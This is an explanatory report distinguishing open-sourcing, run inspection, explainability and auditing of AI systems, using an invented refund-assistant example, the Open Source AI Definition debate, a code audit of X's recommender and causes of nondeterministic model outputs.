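# Inspecting, open-sourcing, explaining and auditing an AI system: how they differ

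## What it means to inspect, open-source, explain and audit an AI system

An AI system is software that uses a trained model to do a job, such as ranking posts, screening job applicants or answering customers. People who build, run, regulate or depend on such systems often want to examine them, and there are four established ways to make this possible. The maker can publish the code. Someone can inspect the record of a single run. Researchers can try to explain why the model produced a particular output. An auditor can assess the whole system against a standard. All four are loosely called "openness" or "transparency", so people can easily ask for one when they need another.

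### The parts of a system

In everyday speech, "model" covers both a trained component and the product around it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the two. It defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs, which developers often create automatically by having it learn from data. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, to make an application that people can use. This report defines a system slightly more broadly, as the model together with the program, data, settings, tools and people around it.

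Not everyone keeps to this split. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a "closed model" as a system that accepts text through an interface, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include pre-processing, one or more language models, and post-processing. The paper's example, ChatGPT in a browser, is a closed system by the definitions above, and a user who sees only the returned text cannot tell which hidden steps shaped it.

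Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A prompt is the input the model processes. Configuration means the values set outside the code that control which parts run and how strongly they act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "retrieval-augmented generation" when a system consults outside material, such as web results or a company database, while it is answering. It uses "scaffolding" for the extra software that helps a model perform a task.

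A run is one execution of the system, with its own inputs, data and outcome. A shop's AI assistant exists overnight, when nobody is writing to it, but a run begins only when a customer sends a message. Two runs of the same system can end differently because the customers asked different things or because the system fetched different data.

### A refused refund

In this simple, invented example, a shop uses an AI assistant to handle refund requests. A customer asks for a refund 20 days after a purchase, and the shop's current policy allows 30 days. The assistant looks up a policy text, puts it in a prompt with the request, and calls a language model to decide. The model's answer is a refusal, which the assistant sends to the customer. The shop owed the customer a refund under its current policy, but the lookup had returned last year's policy, which allowed only 14 days.

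| Part of the system | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Program | The code that receives the request, calls the lookup, assembles the prompt and sends the reply |
| Model | The language model that turns the prompt into a decision |
| Weights | The numbers inside that model |
| Configuration | Values outside the code, such as which model to call and how many policy texts to fetch |
| Fetched data | The policy text that the lookup returned, in this run last year's |
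| Tools | The lookup, and the payment service that sends the money when the answer is yes |
| People | The customer, the staff who maintain the policy texts, whoever handles complaints |

### Four questions about the same refusal

Open source concerns how an AI system is built and whether others may rebuild it. A system or component is open source if its maker releases it with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it, and with the parts people need to do so. The idea comes from ordinary software, where the Open Source Initiative has maintained the definition since 1998. In October 2024 the Initiative released the first version of a definition for AI. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), this definition requires code, parameters (which include the weights) and information about the training data. Critics object that it does not require the data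 itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records continuing disagreement about which components a developer must release, how much documentation is enough, and whether an open source licence may forbid certain uses.

People often mistake two weaker forms of release for open source. "Source available" software has code that everyone can read, but its licence withholds some of the open-source freedoms. A model has open weights if anyone can download the weights, whether or not the developer releases the training code and data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* uses a stricter definition of "open-weight", which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. A shop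 that rents its language model from a vendor could open-source its own program but would still have no weights to release.

Someone who inspects a run to find out what happened to a request wants to see the policy text that the lookup returned on day 20, the prompt that the program sent, the model's output and the reply that reached the customer. A trace is the ordered record of what entered and left each component during one run. Retention is how long the shop keeps that record before deleting it. An engineer who has the trace can also attempt a replay, which means executing the recorded run again with either the stored model outputs or fresh ones.

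*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a framework for auditing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. A logger records a detailed trace of each run: the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the complete context that the surrounding software assembled before each model call, the request as sent to the model's provider, every tool call and every change to a file in the workspace. It also records both the model identifier the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may come to refer to a different model. A researcher can then see what information the agent had at each step instead of guessing from the final output.

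Explainability is how far a person can get a true and understandable account of why a model produced an output. Reading the whole prompt does not show why the model turned it into a refusal. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, "interpretability", for the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it generated a particular output. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between explaining a model's functionality, meaning the general logic by which it gets from inputs to outputs, and explaining a behaviour, meaning how a particular input led to a particular output. Explaining a behaviour does not require knowing every relationship inside the model.

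That definition of explainability requires an explanation to be true, and a plausible one may not be. Suppose the model had written, just before its decision, that 20 days is more than 14. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It would be a plausible reason for the refusal, but it would be a faithful explanation only if it described what actually produced the output. A reader cannot tell whether it did from how sensible the sentence sounds.

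Determining whether the assistant meets a standard across many requests requires an audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of whether something complies with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. The shop's standard might be that every decision follows the policy in force on the day of the request. An auditor would then examine many requests, with the day-20 refusal as one piece of evidence. Auditability consists of the records, access and procedures that make such an assessment possible. The degree of access varies. Auditors with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access can examine the model's internals.

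### Where writers disagree about the words

Mittelstadt writes that there are not yet broadly agreed definitions of "interpretability", "transparency", "explanation" and "explainability", and warns that his own conventions may contradict other people's work.

Verma and colleagues complain that writers often conflate auditability, transparency and explainability, and they define each separately. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Explainability makes the technical and decision-making processes visible and understandable to humans, often in real time. Auditability is the capacity of a system, including the processes used to develop, test, deploy and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards. It does not depend on the system being transparent or explainable. On this account,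 an auditor could establish that the refund assistant breaks the shop's policy even if nobody can explain the language model. Verma and colleagues still call transparency and explainability "critical contributory factors" in effective auditability. They also include "reviewability", a related notion centred on documentation and system logs.

Mittelstadt uses "transparency" for the people and processes around a system, including how they designed it, tested it and govern it. He uses "interpretability" for how the system functions or how it produced a specific output. His third term, "traceability", covers what information an investigator needs, including data that the operator must record while the system runs. If someone demands "transparency" from the shop, Mittelstadt would expect a description of how the shop developed and governs the assistant, while Verma's definition could also include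 information about how the assistant reaches decisions. The word is therefore too vague to be of much use without a definition.

"Explanation" is used even more broadly. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, Bryson's useful kinds include an account of the human actions that led to a system's release, and a log of inputs and decisions that engineers keep for debugging, which she compares to an aeroplane's black box. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) bases explanations to end users on the trace of an agent's run, and predicts that the same material will support inspection and auditing. Telling the customer "the assistant read last year's policy" does explain the refusal in the ordinary sense, but it explains what the system did, while the definition of explainability given above is about the model.

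The sharpest disagreement is over "inspectability", and it is a disagreement about what there is to inspect.

Paris and colleagues treat inspectability as one property of openness and define it as the possibility or right of an outsider to inspect what is inside. They used topic modelling, a statistical method for sorting texts by subject, on about 224,000 article records from many disciplines and identified 98 concepts containing the word "open" or "openness". One theme they found was interactivity between inside and outside, which they divided into access, inspectability, distribution, reuse and collaboration. The scheme is broad enough to include open-label drug trials, where patient and investigator both know which drug the patient is getting, and open-heart surgery.

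Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, apply the word "inspectable" to published code. They studied the recommender code released by the social media platform X and graded each component by how much of its behaviour a reader could reconstruct from the public code repository. A component is "fully inspectable" when both its logic and its values are there. It is "parameter-dependent" when the logic is visible but the values come from outside the code, and "interface only" when the reader can see a call to an external service or proprietary model but not how that service works. The lowest grade is "opaque", for a component that appears in the code only by name. In the refund assistant, a hard-coded rule for laying out the prompt would be fully inspectable, and the call to a vendor's language model would be interface only. These grades describe the released code and don't depend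 on whether anyone is using the system.

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, use "inspectability" to mean something closer to experiment. An inspectability mechanism lets a third party explore the system's behaviour and properties, for example by feeding it artificial inputs with known correct answers and checking the outputs. A consumer agency that sent the refund assistant 500 made-up requests would be inspecting it in this sense, without looking at the customer's case. They call any disclosure of information about how people developed or use a system a "transparency mechanism".

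In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write about agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. The person responsible sets purposes, limits and considerations in advance, and later reviews what the agent did against them. The paper calls a system inspectable if it keeps enough material about each action to make this review possible, and if a human can actually carry it out. A million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would not qualify. Baum, Kiener and colleagues add that people with standing to contest an action, such as a student whose meeting requests the agent kept declining, must also be able to read the record.

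From here on, this report uses "inspectability" in a sense closest to this last one, to mean how far a person entitled to look can see what the system did in a given run. Baum and colleagues use a broader sense. They also want the record to include the reasoning behind each action, and they want people to check the record against a set of norms. This report treats reasons as part of explanation and comparison with a norm as part of audit. It uses the narrow sense mainly because the other senses already have names. Code that anyone can read is open source or source available, and sending in test requests is black-box testing, which auditors do routinely. No other handy word describes being able to find out what happened to one request, which is the first thing the customer on day 20 would want to know. This report notes where a source uses "inspectability" for published code, as Bekavac and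 Mayer do.

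## What publishing code and weights gives the public

Open source grew out of the free software movement. In the 1980s, as Paris and colleagues recount, the movement responded to proprietary programs by demanding that everyone be free to run, study, modify and share code. Its politics put companies off, so people who liked its practices coined the name "open source" for the same freedoms, to avoid the connotations of "free software".

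Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study it, which includes inspecting its components. The Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that many supposedly open models do not grant the freedom to use, because their terms restrict commercial use or limit the number of users.

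Permission to change something is of little use to people who receive it in a form they can't work on. Programmers write source code, which a tool translates into machine instructions that people can run but can hardly edit. The Open Source Initiative's older definition, for software, therefore requires the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer as to what the equivalent for AI was when drafting of the AI definition began.

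### What the definition requires

Under version 1.0, the developer must release the complete source code used to train and run the system, under a licence the Initiative has approved. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data, the training code with its settings, the validation and testing code, and the inference code, which runs the finished model. The developer must also release the parameters, such as the weights, under approved "terms". The drafters avoided the word "licence" for parameters because it is legally unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in learned numbers.

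The requirement for data is looser. The developer must supply "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative distinguishes four kinds of data, and how much the developer must hand over depends on the kind.

| Kind of training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
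| Public: anyone may inspect it for as long as it stays available | Disclose where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Disclose where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, data that identifies patients | Describe in detail what it is, how the developer collected it and what its characteristics are |

The first row needs a qualification because only the answers to frequently asked questions require the developer to share open data. The definition itself requires a description of all the data, plus lists of the public and obtainable data and where to find them. A developer who read the definition alone could reasonably conclude that a list would be enough.

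The Open Source Initiative applies the same requirements to a system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer can't meet them by releasing only one piece. To qualify as open source, weights must come with the code and data information behind them.

Volunteers tried drafts of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI on 13 systems whose makers described them as open. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents online. Of the systems that got a verdict, the Initiative lists Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 as having passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would pass with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative doesn't treat these results as certifications and has no plans to review individual systems.

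### The quarrel over training data

The drafters left training data out of the requirements after a vote. In February 2024, volunteers in four groups, each examining one system, voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. Training code and parameters were rated "required", data preprocessing code "likely required", and training datasets "maybe required". The organisers set the cutoff just above the datasets, a choice the Open Source Initiative itself describes as arbitrary. They then tested whether a definition with that cutoff would include Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States, and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama.

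Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2024) objects in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that without the training sets, the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that built an AI system. He blames the decision to make the definition fit some existing system, which he thinks gave too much influence to parties who stood to gain from having their products declared open source. The test results don't support this suspicion very well. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and X all had systems that failed, and Google's T5 was the only system from a large technology company to pass.

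Kühn believes that public, freely licensed training data is the ideal, but he isn't sure it should be required, and he expects that question to take at least a decade to answer. In the meantime, he wanted the Initiative to call its document "recommendations" rather than a "definition".

Other objectors rejected the argument that closed training data is no worse than the proprietary operating systems on which open source programs have long been able to run. A participant in the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* calls this a false analogy, because someone can run the text editor Emacs on a proprietary system such as macOS and still verify how Emacs behaves, whereas a model's output depends on the data that went into it. A commenter on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, also quotes Tom Callaway's warning that a loophole for data would devalue "open source"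 everywhere else, but disagrees with him.

The main reply is that training data is not source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel's source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the program from it. But even the creators of a large language model find it hard to repeat a training run reliably, and the Open Source Initiative argues that developers who want to modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the original data.

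A second reply is that the law can forbid developers from publishing training data. European copyright law has exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Patients may agree to let developers use their records to build a medical system without agreeing to have those records published. An article on All Things Open, the website of an open source conference, warns that a duty to publish datasets could force developers to break copyright law and would rule out open source AI built on private data. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* adds that nobody can train a good language model entirely on freely licensed text, so a strict rule would leave little except toys and research models.

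The legal reply seems strong. The claim about toys has become less convincing, since by 2025 the Open Source Initiative itself cited the OLMo project, at the research institute AI2, as a source of models trained entirely on open datasets. It is still an open question whether such models can keep up with those trained on everything a company can collect.

The two sides of the dispute over source code are mostly talking about different freedoms, adapting a model and studying it. A developer who wants to adapt a model can do a lot with the weights and the training code. A researcher who wants to know whether the model learned a bias, or was trained on the test questions, needs the training data. The Initiative concedes that this data is important for studying a system. The objectors therefore have the better argument when it comes to finding out how a system came to behave as it does, though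 nobody has shown how to meet their demand lawfully in a field such as medicine.

The dispute has not yet produced a new version of the definition. A conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), promised news of recommendations to the Open Source Initiative's board for an update. In April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the incoming executive director would face a community still concerned about the definition. The Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) announced a first meeting, on 21 October, to examine the definition's impact and practical application. A month later, its *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) still discussed version 1.0 and its future, and listed no successor.

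### When only the weights are open

Many developers release a model's weights but keep the rest private. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its language model R1 in January 2025 but did not publish the training data. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further. The Open Source Initiative lists R1 among the models whose makers are gradually releasing more training code and infrastructure. In the same report, it complains that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean only open weights.

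Supporters of open weights have proposed an Open Weight Definition. According to OpenUK's *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025), it protects the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily the freedoms to study or modify it. This may slightly understate what open weights allow, since further training is a kind of modification and running experiments is a kind of study. Marcus writes in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that users can run and "posttrain" an open-weight model, but can't customise or investigate it nearly as fully as an open source one.

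Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's director, described open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Paris and colleagues report that other writers prefer a graded scale, because developers can release an AI system's many components separately. A threshold helps a lawmaker who wants to exempt open source AI from some duty, and a scale helps a researcher who needs to know which parts are missing.

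### What each released part tells a reader

Suppose the shop with the refund assistant published everything, including a model that met the definition.

The program code would show that the assistant looks up a policy text, builds a prompt, calls the model, and then takes one of two paths, either contacting the payment service or sending a refusal. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains that static analysis, which means examining code without running it, can reveal where a program branches and what kinds of data it can take in and produce, but not always which branch it will take. The published code may also be incomplete, as with X's recommender code, where some components appear only by name.

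The training code would show how the developer cleaned the data, what the training process rewarded, and how long it ran. It would not show what the model learned, because the same code produces different models when run on different text. Readers who also have information about the training data can make better guesses about what the model learned, but they can't be certain.

Weights are the most useful part and also the least readable. They contain whatever made the model turn "14 days" and "day 20" into a refusal, but no line in the file corresponds to a rule about refunds. Kühn describes a model as data collapsed into "a table of floating point numbers", which is roughly what a person sees on opening the file. Researchers can recover some structure from these numbers with a good deal of work, but anyone with suitable hardware can run the model straight away. A consumer group could give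 it last year's policy and a request on day 20, change the policy to 30 days and try again, then test thousands of other variations, all without asking the shop or the model's developer.

### Why disclosure may prove little

Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. When they wrote, legal scholars had been calling for transparency in automated decisions for about twenty years, and publishing the source code seemed the obvious way to provide it.

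Publishing code is often insufficient because reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. The article's best example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in open source code. The error passed the project's review and remained for two years, even though anyone could read the code. Commercial tools designed to find this kind of mistake also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for.

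Deliberate tricks are even harder to spot than accidental bugs like Heartbleed. Kroll and colleagues mention a yearly contest in which programmers write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

Source code reveals even less when a system uses machine learning. In a conventional program, a person wrote the rule for refusing a refund, and a patient reader can find it. A learned model gets its rule from data, so the source code shows only the method of learning. Kroll and colleagues conclude that source code alone teaches a reviewer very little in this case, and that still holds. But a developer who also publishes the weights releases the learned rule, in a form that people can run but can't read. The article doesn't discuss releasing weights, which leaves the public better off than its argument about code would suggest.

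Even if people fully understood a rule, they could still doubt whether the operator used it in a given person's case. Someone chosen for a tax audit, for example, may wonder whether the published formula or an official selected them.

The article's argument that disclosure is often unnecessary relies on tools from cryptography and software verification. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets someone prove that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. An operator could use such tools to show that it applied the same policy to everyone, and that it fixed the policy before it knew who the applicants were, while keeping the policy secret. Kroll and colleagues think secrecy is sometimes justified, since tax cheats would adjust their returns if they knew which signs trigger an audit. But this approach only works if the system is designed for it from the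 start, and it shows only that the operator followed a consistent rule, which may still be a bad one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some of this reflects a mathematical limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine correctly whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never refuses a valid refund". An algorithm that always gives an answer about such a property will be wrong about some programs, even if it can both read their code and run them.

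The theorem rules out a single method that works for every possible program, but engineers can and do prove things about particular programs or restricted classes of programs. Kroll and colleagues cite aviation software checked to ensure that it never crashes, programming languages that prevent the Heartbleed mistake, and entire operating systems that researchers have verified. A checking tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "don't know".

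For a language model, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs, rather than the theorem. If the input and output have a maximum length and the model picks its words without randomness, someone could in principle try every input and record the results. In practice there are far too many inputs to finish, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Kroll and colleagues point out that testers learn little about untested inputs from a test, even when those inputs differ very slightly from the tested one.

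Reading code can reduce the number of tests an analyst needs to run. If the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs identically, the analyst can test one and infer the rest. For example, if the refund assistant's program handles every order number the same way and never passes order numbers to the model, one test covers them all. If the program puts the order number in the prompt, one test is no longer enough, because nothing in the code guarantees that the model will ignore it.

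### What open code is still good for

Publication is still useful, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Kroll and colleagues themselves. They rank black-box testing as the least powerful way to evaluate a system. A tester who can see the code can run every test an outsider can, and can also work out which inputs are likely to make a difference. When two similar customers get different answers, a black-box tester often can't tell why, but someone with the code can check whether the program contains a special case.

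Publishing code also makes defects easier to find because more people can read it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them soon. Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code for two years. In the refund assistant, a volunteer who had never heard of the customer might notice that the program never compares the date on a policy text with today's date. That would be a defect and a plausible cause of the wrong refusal.

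Published weights also give users independence from the vendor. A shop with its own copy can keep using the version it has tested, and its customers' messages need not leave its machines, whereas a shop that rents a model has to accept whatever changes the vendor makes, including withdrawal of the model. Paris and colleagues note that access through a vendor's interface doesn't guarantee this autonomy or privacy. They also caution that few organisations have the resources to train a highly capable model, so publishing the code and training method doesn't mean the public can use them to build one. Independence in AI therefore usually means being able to run and adapt a model that someone else paid to train.

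These benefits are substantial, and they answer Kroll and colleagues' objection where the question is whether a system works properly in general, but they don't help much in finding out what the system did to one person.

### Open systems and inspectable runs

A shop can publish its system, keep records of its runs, do both, or do neither. The wrongly refused customer could face any of these four arrangements.

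Suppose the shop publishes its program, uses a fully open source model, and lets each customer request the trace of her own case. The customer requests hers and finds last year's policy in it. A programmer outside the shop can then find the fault in the public code and propose a fix, and the public doesn't need to see the customer's messages.

A second shop publishes the same code and weights but records nothing. Anyone can study how the lookup works, and a volunteer may well find the missing date check. But when the customer complains, nobody can tell her which policy text the assistant used on day 20. At best, someone can argue that the missing date check probably explains the refusal.

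A third shop publishes nothing. Its program is proprietary, and it rents a model whose weights the vendor keeps secret. But it stores a trace of every request, which the customer can open on her account page. She reads "14 days" in the policy text, compares it with the policy on the shop's website, and has her evidence within minutes. She has to trust that the record is genuine, and Kroll and colleagues warn that people can rewrite logs to describe events that never happened.

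The fourth shop neither publishes its system nor keeps traces, so the customer has only the refusal and her receipt. She may still get her money back by pointing to the 30-day policy. But the shop won't learn that its assistant read the wrong document, and the next customer who writes on day 20 may well get the same answer.

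## Why published code does not account for a particular run

The outcome of a run depends on much more than the program. Call the outcome y. It is a function of eight things:

y = F(c, w, k, u, d, s, r, e)

Here c is the code, w the model's weights, k the configuration, u the user's input, and d the data the system fetches while it runs. The stored state s is what earlier runs left behind, r is the set of random draws, and e is the computing environment, which includes the hardware, the software libraries and whatever else the machine is doing at the time. Someone who knew all eight could in principle work out y, but a reader of the published code knows only c and perhaps fragments of the rest.

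| Argument | In the refusal on day 20 | In the shop's published code? |
|---|---|---|
| Code (c) | The program that looks up a policy, builds the prompt and calls the model | Yes |
| Weights (w) | The numbers inside the language model | No. They are a separate file, if the vendor publishes them at all |
| Configuration (k) | Which model to call, how many policy texts to fetch | Default values at most |
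| User input (u) | The customer's message | No |
| Fetched data (d) | Last year's policy text | No, only the call that fetches it |
| Stored state (s) | Earlier messages in the same conversation, saved copies of documents | No, only the format |
| Random draws (r) | The numbers that helped to pick each word of the model's answer | No, at most the line that asks for them |
| Environment (e) | The machine, its library versions, the other requests it was handling | Partly, as a list of required libraries |

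Suppose only d changes from the day 20 run, so that the lookup returns this year's policy. The assistant would then almost certainly approve the refund. Both runs use the same code, so nobody can tell from the code which one took place. The missing date check makes the mistake possible on every run, but it does harm only when the lookup returns an old policy. The same refusal could also have come from the right policy and a wrong purchase date, or from an unlucky random draw.

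Bekavac and Mayer's code audit of X's recommender is better evidence for this point than a made-up example about a shop, because it concerns a large system that people use.

### Reading X's recommender backwards

X first published large parts of its recommender in March 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. At the first release, Elon Musk promised that anyone interested could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Few people have tested claims like this by reading code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, inspected source code directly.

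The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code, mostly Scala and Java, across dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer didn't try to read all of it. Even a complete reading would have missed much of what determines a user's feed, since the weights, many thresholds and the language model's prompts aren't in the repository.

Instead, they used what they call a backwards walk. They listed the components that X had publicly described as live or recently changed, such as the parts that use Grok, X's language model. Starting at the code that assembles the finished "For You" timeline, they traced each component back to the source of its data. Sometimes that source was in the repository. When it was a model, service, list or setting that the release doesn't contain, they recorded a dead end.

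Before grading a component, they checked that it was reachable, meaning that the pipeline that X registers for the timeline leads to it. They set aside code that nothing calls any more, which builds up in old software. They gave each remaining component one of the four grades from the first section: fully inspectable, parameter-dependent, interface only or opaque.

### One reply on its way to a timeline

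The paper follows a single post through the code. The post is a reply by an author with the paid blue checkmark, and the system is scoring it for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. The system starts with about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opens the timeline.

| Step | What a reader of the code can conclude | What the reader cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The system merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | Which sources were on, and what the external indexes returned |
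| Early filters | A reply gets through only if it is under 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and is new to the viewer | Whether this reply met the conditions, which depends on its timestamp and the viewer's history |
| Adding information | The system attaches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the post suits the viewer and, if a switch is on, Grok's labels | The values themselves, and how the outside services produced them |
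| Ranking | A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the program combines the predictions into a score | The predictions, the weight of each one, and the correction factors in force |
| Late filters | Four filters can remove posts that Grok labels as gore, adult content, spam or violent | Whether the filters were on, and what earns a post one of these labels |
| Mixing | The system combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements, at fixed positions | How the video carousel chooses its videos, because the code of that product is missing |

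The early filters are the easiest part of a run to account for from the code, since it contains both the rule and the 48-hour limit. But the reader still has to get the reply's age from somewhere else.

Ranking is harder. Navi supplies a probability p for each kind of engagement, such as a like or a repost, and the program multiplies each probability by a weight v and adds up the results. Because the author is a stranger to the viewer, the program then multiplies the sum by 0.75, and because the post is a reply, it multiplies by 0.75 again:

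score = 0.75 × 0.75 × (v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + v₁₅p₁₅)

Since 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, the reply keeps about 56% of its base score. But 0.75 is only the code's default, and X can set another value while the system runs. Suppose the reply has a base score of 1.0 and competes with an original post from an account the viewer follows, which scores 0.6. With the defaults, the reply drops to 0.5625 and ranks below the original post. If X had set both factors to 0.9, the reply would score 0.81 and rank above it. Someone who reads only the code can learn that the penalty exists but can't tell which post ranked first.

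A reader learns even less from the weights. The release contains 30, all set to 0.0 by default. With those values, every post would score zero whatever Navi predicted, so X presumably sets the real values elsewhere. The code also has an option, off by default, that multiplies the weights by a random factor that depends on the user and the day. If X has turned it on, the ranking also depends on that factor.

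### Thirteen dead ends and some dead code

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends on the path that serves the timeline. Four concern models and scores: Navi; the alternative ranking model Phoenix; the services that supply similarity scores; and the data and settings behind the author reputation score. Three concern Grok: the prompts and model that produce its labels, the definitions of those labels, and its redacted topic identifiers.

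X also leaves several lists and products out of the release, including a table of "evergreen" posts (which get extra routes into people's feeds), an index of evergreen videos, the source of the verification flags other than the blue one, and the product behind the video carousel. The last two missing items are the production values of the 30 ranking weights and the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix and other components on or off.

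The total of 13 is a poor measure of how much is missing, because some of the missing items matter more than others. Navi and the 30 weights, both missing, probably explain most of why a reply ranked low. The redacted identifiers for Grok's topics explain little, since the code uses those topics only for metrics and logging.

The 2025 update rebuilt the timeline around one pipeline but left three older pipelines in the repository. The old files refer to 36 parameters that the release no longer defines, though the July 2023 version gives default values for all of them. Without the reachability check, they would have been mistaken for 36 more parameters whose values cannot be traced.

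Old code can also mislead people about how the system behaves. One unused filter contains an exception for verified authors, which in 2023 let their posts reach strangers without the usual like or follow from someone in the viewer's network. The release indicates that X no longer gives paying users this advantage, but a reader who found the filter could easily conclude that it does. The release also lacks the 2023 multipliers, which multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Checkmark status is still an input to Navi, but nobody outside X can say how much it counts.

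Bekavac and Mayer limit their findings to the released code. They can't tell which paths are active in production, how often a mechanism takes effect or what users see as a result. They followed the pipelines that the release registers, and X may run different ones. The release also goes out of date quickly. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository had only two substantive updates after its first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025.

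In January 2026 X published a rewritten recommender in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the older repository. The counts of 13, 30 and 36 therefore describe a snapshot from 2025. Musk promised updates to the new code every four weeks, with notes for developers, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The GitHub page of xAI, the company that makes Grok, listed the new repository as last updated on 10 September 2026. The rewrite may have closed some of the gaps, but PPC Land reported that it uses an architecture ported from Grok-1, an earlier language model, which suggests that the recommender now relies more on learned weights and less on readable rules.

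Bekavac and Mayer also note that X's system stores Grok's labels for each post and uses them in every decision about that post. An auditor who ran Grok on the post again might get different labels from the stored ones, even with the right prompt and weights.

### Same model, same prompt, different answer

The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

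pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring option. Suppose the refund assistant's model can output "refuse" or "approve", and "refuse" has a logit 2.2 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses about nine times in ten, and at 0.5, about 99 times in 100. Two customers with identical requests can therefore get different decisions from the same code. The draws come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so someone who has recorded the seed can repeat them.

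At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which should remove r from the list of arguments. In practice, the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an explanation that many engineers did not expect.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so sums may be rounded. If a machine kept only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

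A graphics processor (GPU) can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get the same result each time, down to the last bit. GPUs do many additions at once, and many people had blamed differences between runs on the order of those additions, which they thought depended on which part of the chip finished first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because the computation that produces a token typically contains no operation whose result depends on which part finishes first.

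To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can change from run to run. Each operation runs as a small GPU program called a kernel, and the best way for a kernel to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one row of four numbers. When the row is alone, two processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

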